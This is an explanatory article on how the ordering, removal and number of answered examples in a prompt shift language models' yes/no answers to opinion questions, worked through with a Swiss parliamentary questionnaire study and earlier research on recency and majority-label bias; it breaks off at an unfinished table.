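# How the Order and Number of Examples in a Prompt Change a Language Model's Yes/No Answers to Opinion Questions

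## Asking a language model a yes/no question, with and without examples

A language model is a program that continues text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on one. Researchers ask these models opinion questions about topics such as taxes, policing or the environment to find out which way a model leans. They often ask for a "yes" or "no" because such answers are easy to count and compare with human surveys. Sometimes they put a list of other questions before the one they want answered, each already answered "yes" or "no". Reordering, shortening or removing that list can change which way the model leans.

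### The prompt and its examples

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given an input text, called the prompt, it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and these probabilities sum to one (*Certain but not Probable?*, 2025). To write a reply, the software draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

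An in-context example is a question and its answer, placed in the prompt before the target question, which is the one of interest. The terms "few-shot" and "zero-shot" come from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper on OpenAI's model GPT-3. A few-shot prompt contains some examples (typically 10 to 100 in the GPT-3 tests), and a zero-shot prompt contains none. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the examples as a pattern that maps inputs to outputs. They affect the answer only as text in the prompt and don't change the model's parameters, the numbers set during training.

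A few-shot prompt with three examples could look like this:

> Please answer each question with "yes" or "no".
>
> Should the state legalise cannabis? yes
>
> Should the government widen busy motorways? no
>
> Should the voting age fall to 16? yes
>
> Should the country build new nuclear power plants?

The last line is the target question, and the measurement is of the token that follows it. Without the three answered lines, the prompt is zero-shot. The questions are simplified from a Swiss political questionnaire used in *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (Haller, Vamvas and colleagues, 2025), which put sixty answered questions before each target question. With a chat model, each question is entered as a user message and each answer as the model's reply, even though the model did not write those answers.

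If the motorway question and the voting-age question swap places, the prompt still contains two "yes" answers and one "no" describing the same respondent, but the answer nearest the target question is now "no". Each ordering of the examples is a permutation. Three examples have six permutations, but sixty have more than 10^81, so a study using sixty examples can test only a sample of the possible orders.

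### From token probabilities to a yes-probability

More than one token can express the same answer. Haller and colleagues add up the probabilities of case variants such as "Yes" and "YES". *RBCorr* (Bhatt and Ivanova, 2026), a study of answer preferences in twelve models, also combines the versions of a word with and without a leading space, which are separate tokens. Software usually returns the logarithm of each probability, so researchers have to convert these back to probabilities before adding them.

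Say the variants of "yes" total 0.30, the variants of "no" total 0.20, and the remaining 0.50 lies on other tokens. The yes-probability is the share of "yes" in what the two answers received together:

yes-probability = 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.20) = 0.60

The log-odds express the same balance as the natural logarithm of a ratio:

log-odds = ln(0.30 / 0.20) = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41

Log-odds of zero mean an even split between "yes" and "no", and negative log-odds mean a lean towards "no". Yes-probability and log-odds can each be calculated from the other, but equal changes in probability can be unequal changes in log-odds. A rise in yes-probability from 0.50 to 0.60 is a rise of 0.41 in log-odds, while a rise from 0.89 to 0.99 is a rise of 2.50. Comparing a model whose yes-probability is near 0.50 with one whose yes-probability is near 0 or 1 can therefore give different results on the two scales, so anyone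 reporting an order effect needs to specify which scale they used.

Anyone who can run an open-weight model can see the probability it gives every possible next token, but commercial services show much less. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) tested the model endpoints on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access, and got log-probabilities from 164 of the 710 that responded. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) found that only OpenAI's GPT models still returned them among the leading commercial families. Claude had never returned them, and Google withdrew them from Gemini with version 3.1 Pro.

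If a service returns only text, a researcher can ask the same question many times in separate conversations and count the answers. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) tried this on an open model, OLMo-7B, and reports a correlation of 0.71 with one sample per prompt and 0.92 with sixteen. Counting loses precision, though. If the true yes-probability is 0.60, a hundred yes/no replies estimate it with a standard error of about 0.05, which can hide a small order effect. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, needed 1.35 million calls to cover ten commercial models and twenty moral dilemmas, each worded in many ways.

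### What the normalisation hides

Dividing by the total probability of "yes" and "no" ignores every other way the model might begin its reply. If the probabilities in the example above were 0.003 for "yes" and 0.002 for "no", the yes-probability would still be 0.60 and the log-odds would still be 0.41, but the model would begin a reply with either word only once in two hundred attempts. The other 99.5 percent of the probability might be on words that begin a refusal, a long balanced essay, or a clear answer in other words. For example, "Absolutely" takes probability away from "yes" although it means the same thing. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) describes this problem for multiple-choice questions, where "PC" can take probability away from "computer".

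*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues, 2023) shows that synonyms cannot reverse the answer if the probability outside the listed options is smaller than the gap between the top two options. In the first example, the outside probability is 0.50 and the gap is only 0.10, so the model's answer would be "no" if most of that 0.50 were on phrases that mean "no". To rule out such a reversal when the yes-probability is 0.60, "yes" and "no" must together hold at least 0.83 of the probability. When the yes-probability is 0.90, 0.56 is enough.

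A simple remedy is to report the total probability of the valid answers and drop the cases where it is low. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) does this for numerical answers, and in analyses that need the full distribution it excludes cases where the total is below 0.90. For yes/no questions, that threshold is strict enough for most purposes, but a yes-probability between about 0.44 and 0.56 could still cross 0.5.

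Many services return only the most likely tokens, often twenty, and Haller and colleagues used the top ten. If neither "yes" nor "no" is on the list, the yes-probability is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero.

### Base models, instruction-tuned models and the reason for examples

That failure is common in base models. Developers train a base model only to continue text, and a question on its own has many plausible continuations, such as another question, a newspaper paragraph or a list of options. An instruction-tuned model, which is a base model trained further to follow instructions, is much more likely to reply to "Please answer yes or no" with one of the two words. When Haller and colleagues gave zero-shot prompts to the base versions of two open model families, Llama 3.1 and OLMo, "yes" and "no" were usually missing from the ten most likely next tokens.

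Adding examples to the prompt largely fixes this problem. After several lines that end in "yes" or "no", the likely continuation is another "yes" or "no", even for a model that was not trained to follow instructions. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that a single example displaying the answer options sharply raised the total probability of those options in all six models they tested. They used exam and commonsense quiz questions and models from 2023 or earlier, but the mechanism does not depend on the subject.

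The same experiments show that getting a model to answer in the right format is different from getting it to answer correctly. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions, showing models the answer options without any examples raised the total probability they gave those options from 0 to 67 percent on average. Adding the question raised that total by only about 3 points but raised accuracy by about 12. For two of the base models, GPT-3 curie and OPT 30B, accuracy tended to be lower where the total was higher. So even if a prompt reliably gets a model to produce "yes" or "no", the relative probabilities of the two words may mean little.

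Examples have other uses in opinion research. They let a researcher give the same prompt to a base model and its instruction-tuned version to study how the extra training affected the model's leanings. They can also keep the answer more consistent when the target question is reworded, which was the main reason for the Swiss design. But every example contains an answer as well as a format, and the model may follow both.

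Instruction-tuned models need the format less, but their answers can be harder to read from first-token probabilities. Such a model may open with "My answer is", and the first token then gives little information about the answer. *My Answer is C* (2024) documents the mismatch between first-token probabilities and written answers on questions from Pew Research Center surveys. *Look at the Text* (2024) explains that researchers began ranking the options by probability because early base models followed instructions so poorly that their written completions were hard to interpret. That reason no longer applies to models that can write out an answer.

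In *Survey Response Generation*, Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) compared eight ways of getting closed answers from ten open models and advised against using token probabilities. They presented the same options in different formats and orders and measured how well the answers agreed, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. For models of 32 to 70 billion parameters, first-token probabilities scored 0.27, and a method that forced the model to write out one of the valid options scored 0.74. The models were imitating particular voters from a short description, which differs from giving an opinion without such a description, and the prompts contained no answered questions to establish a format. The result is still a good reason to check a sample of written answers before trusting the first token.

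### Biased relative to what?

Answer bias is a systematic lean towards "yes" or towards "no", and a lean needs a reference point. Three are in use.

The simplest baseline for measuring yes/no bias is an even split between "yes" and "no" answers. In *Estimating and Correcting Yes-No Bias in Language Models*, Bhatt and Ivanova (2025) subtract the number of "no" answers from the number of "yes" answers and divide by the number of questions. Zero is the right target because they chose factual questions, exactly half of which have "yes" as the correct answer. An unbiased model wouldn't necessarily split its answers evenly on a set of political questions.

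The second reference point is a human population. To compute a bias score, Haller and colleagues average the model's probability of answering "yes" over prompts that contain different respondents' answers, then subtract the share of those respondents who answered "yes" to the target question. The third reference point is the model's own zero-shot answer, which isolates the effect of the examples. It is unavailable for a base model that does not answer "yes" or "no" without examples.

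The direction of a model's bias can depend on what its answer is compared with. Suppose a model gives a yes-probability of 0.60 with the examples in one order, 0.48 with them in another, and 0.40 with no examples (zero-shot), while 75 percent of human respondents said "yes". The 0.60 answer leans toward "yes" compared with the model's other two answers, but toward "no" compared with the human responses.

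| Reference point | Value | Bias, first order | Bias, second order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | 0.50 | +0.10 | −0.02 |
| Human respondents | 0.75 | −0.15 | −0.27 |
| Model's zero-shot answer | 0.40 | +0.20 | +0.08 |

In the first order, the model leans towards "yes" by two of the standards and towards "no" by the other. Reordering the examples lowers the figure by 0.12 in every row, because the reference point cancels when one order is subtracted from the other. This fall made the model less biased relative to an even split and to its own zero-shot answer, but more biased relative to the human respondents. A claim that some arrangement of examples "reduces bias" therefore means little without a stated standard.

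An even split is also an awkward ideal because a model can meet it while giving no sign of responding to what the question asks. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) put census questions to base models and averaged their answers over random orders of the answer options. The answers were spread almost evenly over the options, whatever the question or the size of the model, so these models are free of bias by the first standard.

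### Questions without an answer key

Most of what researchers know about the effects of example order comes from classification tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive. Those tasks have correct answers, so a bias towards one answer word shows up as lower accuracy.

In *RBCorr*, for instance, the base model Llama 3.1 8B was given a prompt with two examples and scored 59.0 percent on a set of reading questions with equal numbers of correct "yes" and "no" answers. About 91 percent of its answers were the same word. With that split, a model cannot score above 59 percent on a balanced set, however well it understands the text, so the lean toward one word accounts for essentially all the errors. When Bhatt and Ivanova estimated the lean from a balanced sample of 100 questions and subtracted it, accuracy rose by 28.9 points. They used the answer key to balance the sample and, afterwards,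 to confirm that the subtraction had recovered knowledge the model already had.

An opinion question has no correct answer, so neither 0.60 nor 0.48 can be marked as the wrong yes-probability for a question about nuclear power. If reordering the examples moves a model from one to the other, no accuracy score falls and nothing in the output signals a fault. A researcher who ran only one order would report a mild lean towards "yes" or a near-even split, depending on the order, and either result would look like a finding about the model. Human survey answers can't serve as the correct answers either, because a model that disagrees with the Swiss parliament about nuclear power has not made a mistake.

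We also can't tell from the yes-probability alone whether a model is responding to the issue or favouring a particular word. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, found that models lean towards "no" whether it signals agreement or disagreement, so a low yes-probability can come from a preference for the word "no".

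## An experiment with a Swiss political questionnaire

Haller and colleagues presented their Swiss study at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics in Vienna in July 2025. Without examples, the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B could switch from "no" to "yes" when they reworded a question without changing its meaning. They added the sixty answered questions to prevent that. The answer then depended on those examples, so they also tested the effect of reordering them or removing some, which they describe in two pages of an appendix.

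### The politicians and their answers

The questions come from Smartvote, a Swiss website where candidates and voters fill in the same questionnaire and voters learn which candidates agree with them. The site has run since 2003 and made 2.1 million recommendations in 2023 (Barmettler, 2026, *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*). Haller and colleagues used the published answers of 192 of the 200 people who won seats in parliament that year. These respondents cover the whole Swiss political spectrum. Barmettler counts 58 from the right-wing Swiss People's Party, 41 Social Democrats and 21 Greens, with most of the others from three parties in between.

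Sixty of the questions concern policy, and these became the in-context examples. Seven others ask for agreement or disagreement with a general statement, and these became the target questions:

- innocent people have nothing to fear from state security measures
- a free market benefits everyone in the long run
- the state needs to redistribute income and wealth
- children do best when one parent stays at home full-time
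- digitalisation brings many more opportunities than risks
- punishing criminals matters more than reintegrating them
- the environment needs stronger protection, even at the expense of growth

The politicians were fairly evenly divided on five of the seven. The exceptions were parenting, where 70.1 percent disagreed, and digitalisation, where 88.9 percent agreed.

Smartvote's policy questions offer four answers ("yes", "rather yes", "rather no" and "no"), which the researchers merged into "yes" and "no". The seven attitude statements use a seven-point scale, so they counted the three points on each side of neutral as "yes" or "no" and dropped neutral answers. This left 1,222 pairs of a politician and a target question.

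### How the questionnaire becomes a prompt

Haller and colleagues call their task Questionnaire Modeling. A prompt contains one politician's answers to all sixty policy questions, followed by a target question, and the model has to predict how that politician answered it. The instruction to respond with "yes" or "no" comes before every question. The examples always follow Smartvote's order, which starts with a question about raising the retirement age and ends with one about Swiss neutrality.

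One politician's answers, used as examples, could push the model towards that politician's side, so the researchers ran the prompt again with each of the other politicians' answers and averaged the results. The average still depends on the examples, but these now come from a whole parliament.

The researchers tested Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters and OLMo with 7 billion, each as a base model and as an instruction-tuned model. They also tested the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 405B and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Base models received the same chat format as the instruction-tuned ones, so that any difference between them would come from the training. The service that ran the 405B model returned a probability only for the token the model had just produced, so the researchers forced the model to produce "yes" and then "no" to get both probabilities.

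### The bias score and personalization accuracy

Two measures are calculated from the same predictions. The bias score is the average yes-probability minus the share of politicians who answered "yes". Personalization accuracy is the share of politicians whose real answer matches the word, "yes" or "no", that the model rates more likely. If neither word is among the ten most likely tokens, the prediction counts as wrong.

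On the environment statement, 52.0 percent of the politicians answered "yes". Adding 52.0 to each published bias score gives the model's average yes-probability, in percent:

| Model | Average yes-probability | Bias score | Personalization accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 65.1 | +13.1 | 81.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 82.6 | +30.6 | 66.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, base | 56.5 | +4.5 | 77.4 |
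| Llama 3.1 70B, instruction-tuned | 62.8 | +10.8 | 88.7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, instruction-tuned | 50.7 | −1.3 | 94.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 93.9 | +41.9 | 52.5 |

GPT-3.5 predicted "yes" for almost every politician and was right about as often as if it had always predicted "yes". Llama 405B's predictions averaged close to an even split, with "yes" for most of the politicians who agreed and "no" for most of those who did not.

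A model can also have a bias score near zero and still predict very poorly. On the statement about punishing criminals, the base version of Llama 70B had a bias score of −2.9 and a personalization accuracy of 24.1 percent. The politicians were almost evenly split on that statement, and a coin toss would have been right about half the time. The model was wrong for about three in four politicians, but its bias score stayed near zero because its errors in the two directions nearly cancelled.

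A model that followed every politician perfectly would have a bias score of zero on every question, whatever it would answer without examples. Haller and colleagues accept this limitation and warn that the low scores of large models do not rule out biases when the prompt gives no context.

### What the models did with sixty answers

Larger instruction-tuned models made better use of the examples. Average personalization accuracy was 64.1 percent for Llama 8B, 83.9 percent for 70B and 88.8 percent for 405B, compared with 61.6 percent for always guessing the majority answer. The average absolute bias score fell from 28.7 points for 8B to 9.4 for 70B and 5.0 for 405B. GPT-3.5 was close to Llama 8B on both measures. Higher accuracy was associated with smaller bias across models and questions (a correlation of −0.63), but the correlation was significant for only three of the seven questions when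 each was analyzed separately.

On some questions the examples hardly mattered. Four instruction-tuned models, including Llama 70B and GPT-3.5, had an accuracy of exactly 70.1 percent on the parenting statement. The same share of politicians disagreed with the statement, so the models evidently predicted "no" for every politician. Each model's average probability of "yes" was below 4 percent, so close to zero that an order effect on this question would look small on the probability scale the researchers used.

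The two base versions of Llama were 77 to 82 percent accurate on the statements about redistribution and the environment, but only 15 to 31 percent accurate on those about state security, parenting and punishing criminals, far below the 50 percent expected from guessing. A "yes" is typically a left-wing answer to the first two statements and a right-wing answer to the other three.

Majority-label bias, a pull towards the more frequent answer among the examples, would produce this pattern. Most of the sixty policy questions propose something that the left tends to favour, such as a minimum wage, longer parental leave or a ban on single-use plastic, so a left-wing politician's prompt would contain more "yes" answers than a right-wing politician's. If the model's yes-probability rises with the number of "yes" answers, its predictions for left-wing politicians lean towards "yes" on every target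 question, including the ones where those politicians say "no". This explanation is an inference from the published accuracies, and Haller and colleagues did not test it. If it is right, the base models relied partly on how many examples were answered "yes", while the instruction-tuned models relied on the political positions those answers expressed.

Instruction tuning also reversed the sign of some scores. On parenting, Llama 70B went from +21.0 to −26.5 and Llama 8B from +17.7 to −28.9. When the researchers sorted the answers into liberal and conservative, only GPT-3.5 leaned mostly one way, towards the liberal side.

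### Rewording the question and randomising the answers

To measure the gain in stability, Haller and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write fifty paraphrases of each target statement and calculated how much the bias score varied across them. They used a tenth of the politicians to save computing time. They reworded only the target statement and left the examples unchanged.

They also ran a control in which each example question received a random "yes" or "no". The questions, format and prompt length stayed the same, but the answers no longer reflected anyone's views. The table gives the standard deviation of the bias score across paraphrases, averaged over the seven statements, for the instruction-tuned models. Values are in percentage points.

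| Model | Zero-shot | Random answers | Real answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.3 | 16.5 | 16.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25.7 | 17.4 | 14.5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 30.1 | 19.9 | 11.5 |
| OLMo 7B | 37.4 | 11.6 | 11.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 25.2 | 21.5 | 21.7 |

Adding examples to the prompt made every model's answers vary less. For Llama 8B, OLMo and GPT-3.5, examples with random answers reduced the variation as much as examples with real ones, so the improvement must come from something both kinds of prompt share. Haller and colleagues suggest that the models pick up patterns such as the set of permitted answers. Real answers reduced variation much more than random ones only for the two larger Llama models. For the 405B model, random answers reduced it by about 10 points and real ones by another 8.

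The averages hide large differences between questions. On punishing criminals, the three Llama models and GPT-3.5 varied less without examples, with standard deviations of 0.8 to 6.6 points, compared with 4.6 to 12.1 with real answers. On digitalisation, Llama 405B still varied by 38.4 points with real answers, down from 46.9. Its bias score for the original wording of that statement was +6.8, which suggests a mild lean, but another wording could change the score by much more than that.

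A model that never changes its answer also shows low variation. OLMo base, for example, had a standard deviation of 0.0 on three of the seven statements because its yes-probability was practically zero however the statement was worded.

Random and real answers gave similar stability in several models but different bias scores. Haller and colleagues report that the sign reversed in some cases, including the base version of Llama 70B on the environment and Llama 405B on the free market. With real answers, those scores were +4.5 and +2.1, with standard errors of 3.8 and 3.6, so a fairly small shift could have taken them past zero. It matters more that similarly stable prompts can produce different results, because a researcher who had run only the random version would have found similarly reassuring stability and reported a different lean.

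A plausible explanation for the shifts is that real answers let a capable model infer where a politician stands, which brings its average closer to the human one. Random answers describe nobody, so the model's answers would depend on other influences, including its own leanings and the format.

### Changing the order

To test the effect of order, Haller and colleagues shuffled the sixty examples into six new orders. Three kept the original last example at the end, and three ended with a different one. Each contained all sixty answers, so a change in the bias score could come only from the order.

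They conclude that the scores are particularly sensitive to position and that the last example strongly influences the output, a pattern known as recency bias. They chart the bias score for each question but give no effect sizes in the text. The study is therefore better evidence of which position matters than of how many points it shifts the score.

Averaging over politicians makes the effect harder to see. In the original order, the last example asks whether Switzerland should return to strict neutrality and largely give up economic sanctions. If another question takes its place, the final word before the target question changes only for politicians who answered the two questions differently. It changes from "no" to "yes" for some of them and from "yes" to "no" for others, so the changes partly cancel in the average.

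Suppose that a final "yes" raises a model's yes-probability by 20 points compared with a final "no". If 30 percent of the politicians said "yes" to the old last question and 70 percent said "yes" to the new one, the average rises by 0.40 × 20 = 8 points. If both questions had the same share of "yes" answers, the average would not change, even though many individual predictions might have changed by 20 points. A flat line in such a chart can mean either that the last answer has no effect or that increases for some politicians cancelled out decreases for others.

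The comparison also changes both the topic and the answer of the last example, and the topic right before the target question may affect the model's response. To isolate the effect of the answer, a researcher would keep the same question in the last example and switch its answer between "yes" and "no".

Six permutations is also a small sample. Even if the last example had no effect, the three scores that share it would all be higher or all be lower than the other three 10% of the time, because 2 of the 20 ways to split six scores into two groups of three put the three highest in one group. Agreement across many questions and models would be much stronger evidence, but if every chart uses the same six permutations, that evidence is weaker than the number of charts suggests.

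Each chart includes a 95 percent confidence interval around the original score, but a permutation that falls inside it could still reflect a genuine order effect. On the environment statement, the published standard error is 3.8 points, which gives an interval of about 7 points on either side. The error is the same for seven of the eight models, so it seems to reflect uncertainty about the human share of "yes" answers and hardly any about the model. Every permutation uses the same politicians, so this uncertainty does not affect the difference between two orders, and a shift of only 3 or 4 points could be an order effect.

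### Removing examples

In the removal test, Haller and colleagues took away a random 25, 50 or 75 percent of the examples, which left 45, 30 or 15. They made two versions at each level, one with the original last example and one without it. They again found that the last example had a strong influence. Removing examples seemed to change the bias scores more than reordering them did, but the researchers say they cannot tell whether the cause was the shorter prompt or the loss of particular examples.

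Removing examples from a prompt changes more than their number. A prompt with fifteen examples is shorter, but it may also have a different balance of "yes" and "no" answers, and it may lack the questions that help predict the politician's answer to the target question. Questions on a minimum wage and a national inheritance tax, for example, are probably more useful for predicting a view on redistribution than the one on wolves and lynxes. With only one random selection for each condition, it is hard to tell whether a change in the score comes from the number of examples or from which ones were selected. A better design draws many selections and orders at each length, as Schoch and Ji do in *Monte Carlo Sampling for Analyzing In-Context Examples*.

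Removing information about the politicians can also raise the bias score without strengthening the model's default lean towards yes or no. Llama 405B scores near zero on most questions because its answers closely match the politicians' answers. With less information about each politician, its answers would match less closely, and its average could move away from the politicians' average towards the answer it gives by default.

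The zero-shot prompt, which has no examples, adds the words "Your response:" after the question. The longer prompts do not contain these words, so the last step of the removal test changes the wording as well as removing the examples. The study starts from the premise that models are sensitive to wording, so this change could itself affect the answers.

The zero-shot prompt is also identical for all 192 politicians, so it produces a single yes-probability for each question. The other prompts produce many different probabilities, which are then averaged. If these predictions follow the politicians, their average will usually be less extreme than a single prediction of 0.99. This averaging explains part of the gap between the zero-shot score and the others. The base models often have no zero-shot score to compare.

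### OLMo and the answer "no"

Haller and colleagues found that, with the full set of examples, OLMo base answered "no" all 1,222 times and the instruction-tuned version did so 1,156 times. They treat this as label bias, a preference for the word "no" whatever the question asks. When examples were removed to shorten the context, the base model no longer always answered "no", a change that probably has little to do with politics.

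The length of the prompt may explain it. *Model Card for OLMo 7B*, from Ai2, the non-profit that developed the model, lists a context length of 2,048 tokens, which is the longest text the model can handle properly. Sixty examples with their instructions and chat markers come to an estimated 2,700 tokens or so. Removing a quarter of them would bring the prompt to about the limit, and removing half would bring it well below. Llama 3.1 accepts up to 128,000 tokens, so it would not have had this problem. This explanation is an inference, and nobody appears to have tested it by counting the tokens and running OLMo just below and just above the limit. If it is correct, shortening the prompt fixed a malfunction, and the change in OLMo's scores is poor evidence about how examples influence opinions.

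The count of 1,222 also does not fit the other published results. On the environment statement, 52.0 percent of the politicians answered "yes", so the bias score should be no lower than −52.0, but OLMo base has −67.9. The simplest explanation is that for some politicians neither "yes" nor "no" was among the ten most likely tokens, and that the bias score leaves these politicians out.

The share of missing answers can be calculated from the two measures. If the yes-probability was practically zero for every included politician, a score of −67.9 means that 67.9 percent of them had answered "yes" and 32.1 percent "no". The accuracy of 23.7 percent covers all politicians and counts missing answers as errors. Since the model could be right only about included politicians who had answered "no", the included share is 23.7 / 32.1, or about 74 percent, which leaves about 26 percent missing. The same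 calculation for the other six statements gives missing shares between 18 and 35 percent. The published standard errors are consistent with these estimates, because they are larger for OLMo base on most statements, by about as much as expected from the smaller group.

The model more often failed to produce either "yes" or "no" when the examples came from politicians on the right. Among the politicians who remained, 67.9 percent favoured stronger environmental protection, against 52.0 percent of all respondents, and only 25.7 percent put punishing criminals before reintegrating them, against 48.9 percent of all respondents. The sixty questions were the same in every prompt, so the answers must have made the difference, although the figures do not show how. The examples therefore affected the model's output in a way that the yes-probability could not measure, even though they had seemed to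 have no effect at all.

### The same questionnaire with newer models

The newest models in the study date from July 2024, and no later work has repeated its order test on the same questions with current models. Two papers from 2026 used the questionnaire for other purposes, and their results give some idea of which findings still hold for newer models.

Barmettler gave the questionnaire to 66 models between January 2025 and March 2026, without any answered examples. All 66 fell into a narrow cluster to the left of the parliament's centre, whichever country they came from. Haller and colleagues did not find that the models they tested leaned in a common direction. The politicians' answers they used as examples could explain the difference, since these draw a model towards the positions of 192 people from all parties. But Barmettler also asked in German, offered four possible answers and included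 arguments for and against each proposal, and any of these differences could have contributed.

Berdoz, Billeter and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Boosts Opinion Alignment in LLMs*, used in-context examples as a baseline for their own training method. They had models predict the answers of 18 Swiss candidates to policy questions, and each prompt included about four of the candidate's answers on the same topic as examples. They scored the predictions with macro-F1, which averages the model's success on "yes" and on "no" and so gives little credit for always giving the same answer. Random guessing scores 50, and always giving the majority answer scores 37. Llama 3.1 8B scored 56, Qwen3 8B scored 60 and Magistral 24B scored 66.

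Qwen3 and Magistral, two newer models of modest size, also predicted a politician's answers only somewhat better than chance from a handful of examples. These scores do not show whether four examples do worse than sixty, because both the prompts and the target questions differ from those in the original study. Across eight runs, the score had a standard deviation of 5.7 points for Llama and 0.4 for Magistral.

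## What reordering the examples does

In the Swiss permutations, the last example seemed to matter most, but Haller and colleagues did not report how many points it shifted the answer. Other researchers have measured order effects in more detail, mostly on tasks with correct answers. The last example had a strong influence in several of these experiments, but not all.

### Range, standard deviation and the quantity behind them

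Order sensitivity is how much a measured quantity varies across permutations of a fixed set of examples. It can be measured by the range or the standard deviation of the results. The range is the gap between the highest and lowest results, and it tends to grow as a researcher tries more permutations, because each new order can only widen the gap or leave it unchanged. The standard deviation is roughly the typical distance from the average, and it does not tend to grow with the number of permutations. If the results follow a bell curve, the range over 24 permutations is about four standard deviations.

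Most studies report how much accuracy varies across orders, which can differ greatly from how much the yes-probability varies. Stable accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a model's lean toward "yes" or "no" is stable. On a yes/no question, accuracy changes only when the yes-probability crosses 0.5. A new order that raises it from 0.55 to 0.95 leaves accuracy unchanged, while a rise from 0.49 to 0.51 changes the answer. Changes can also cancel across questions. If a new order turns ten wrong "no" answers into correct "yes" answers, and ten correct "no" answers into wrong "yes" answers, accuracy stays the same although the model answers "yes" twenty more times.

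### A toy model with four examples

Suppose that each of four examples pushes the log-odds towards its own answer. The push is 0.2 for the first example, 0.3 for the second, 0.5 for the third and 1.0 for the last. A "yes" counts as positive and a "no" as negative, and the target question adds nothing of its own. With the answers yes, yes, no, no:

log-odds = 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.5 − 1.0 = −1.0

yes-probability = 1 / (1 + e^1.0) ≈ 0.27

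With no, no, yes, yes, the log-odds are +1.0 and the yes-probability is 0.73. Four examples have 24 permutations, but two "yes" and two "no" answers can form only six patterns, and each pattern covers four of the permutations:

| Answers, first to last | Log-odds | Yes-probability |
|---|---|---|
| yes, yes, no, no | −1.0 | 0.27 |
| yes, no, yes, no | −0.6 | 0.35 |
| no, yes, yes, no | −0.4 | 0.40 |
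| yes, no, no, yes | +0.4 | 0.60 |
| no, yes, no, yes | +0.6 | 0.65 |
| no, no, yes, yes | +1.0 | 0.73 |

The average is 0.50, which means no lean overall, but the range is 0.46 and the standard deviation is 0.17.

Recency bias, the pull towards the answers of the last examples, comes from the unequal weights. If every weight were 0.5, all six patterns would give 0.50. Majority-label bias would remain, because three "yes" answers and one "no" would give log-odds of 1.0 in any order. With the original weights, the two biases can oppose each other. Three "yes" answers followed by a "no" give exactly 0.50, but moving the "no" to the front gives 0.83.

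The same weights change the yes-probability less if the target question itself adds 3.0 to the log-odds. The six patterns then give yes-probabilities between 0.88 and 0.98, a range of 0.10 instead of 0.46, although the range in log-odds is still 2.0.

Real models are less tidy, because an example's topic can matter as well as its position.

### Where the two biases were first measured

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues named majority-label bias and recency bias in *Calibrate Before Use* (2021). They had the 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 classify film reviews as positive or negative, using ten sets of four examples in all 24 possible orders. Depending on the order, accuracy ranged from 54.3 percent, close to guessing, to 93.4 percent. In a prompt with two examples, swapping them cut accuracy from 88.5 to 51.3 percent.

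To find the cause, Zhao and colleagues counted how often the model predicted "positive" on a test set with equal numbers of positive and negative reviews. After two positive examples followed by two negative ones, the model heavily favoured "negative". After three positive examples followed by one negative, nearly 90 percent of its predictions were still "negative", so recency outweighed the majority label. The toy weights give only a tie here. For GPT-3, the last example must have counted for more than the other three combined, unless the model was already biased towards "negative".

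GPT-3 showed a similar pattern when the researchers asked it for facts. It repeated the answers from the first two examples about 8 percentage points more often than they were correct, the third answer 14 points more often, and the fourth 16 points more often.

These biases mostly shifted all the predictions in one direction. With one prompt, the model gave too many reviews a high probability of being positive. Raising the threshold for counting a review as positive from 0.50 to 0.68 brought accuracy to 94 percent. The model could still tell good reviews from bad ones, but the prompt had moved the threshold that separated them. Zhao and colleagues based their correction, contextual calibration, on this observation. Nobody can find the right threshold for an opinion question by measuring accuracy in this way.

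In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) found that an order that works well for one model may work poorly for another. They ranked the 24 possible orders of four film reviews by accuracy for several sizes of GPT-2 and GPT-3. The rankings for the GPT-3 models with 2.7 and 175 billion parameters had almost nothing in common, with a rank correlation of 0.05. One order gave 88.7 percent accuracy with the largest GPT-2 model and 51.6 percent with the next largest. How well each of the six patterns of positive and negative answers worked also varied from model to model.

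This is compatible with a general recency bias, because accuracy also depends on the lean a model already has. If a model tends to predict "positive", a list that ends with negative examples can offset that tendency and raise accuracy. The same list would lower accuracy for a model that tends to predict "negative", even if both models had the same recency bias. This explanation is an inference, but it fits the same paper's finding that most of the poor orders led to very lopsided predictions. Researchers therefore can't treat an order that gives balanced answers with one model as neutral for others.

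Lu and colleagues also found that a larger model's accuracy could vary much less than a smaller model's on one task and still vary widely on another. Across runs that differed in both the examples and their order, the standard deviation of accuracy on film reviews was 10.7 percentage points for the 2.7B model and 0.6 for the 175B model. When the task was to classify sentences as subjective or objective, the 175B model still had a standard deviation of 7.3 points.

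### Majority-label bias in yes/no verdicts

Majority-label bias also appears in newer models. *From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks* (2025) describes an experiment with multiple-choice exam questions in which every example had the same correct answer letter. This changed accuracy considerably in smaller models and somewhat in larger ones.

An experiment from November 2026 is closer to an opinion survey, because the model answers "yes" or "no". In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) used Llama 3.1 8B to judge whether answers to questions about videos matched the reference answers. Each prompt contained four example verdicts. For each of two video collections, the researchers varied how many of these verdicts were "yes" and had the model judge the same 200 answers each time. The table gives the percentage of answers that the model accepted.

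| Verdicts in the examples | NExT-QA videos | MSVD-QA videos |
|---|---|---|
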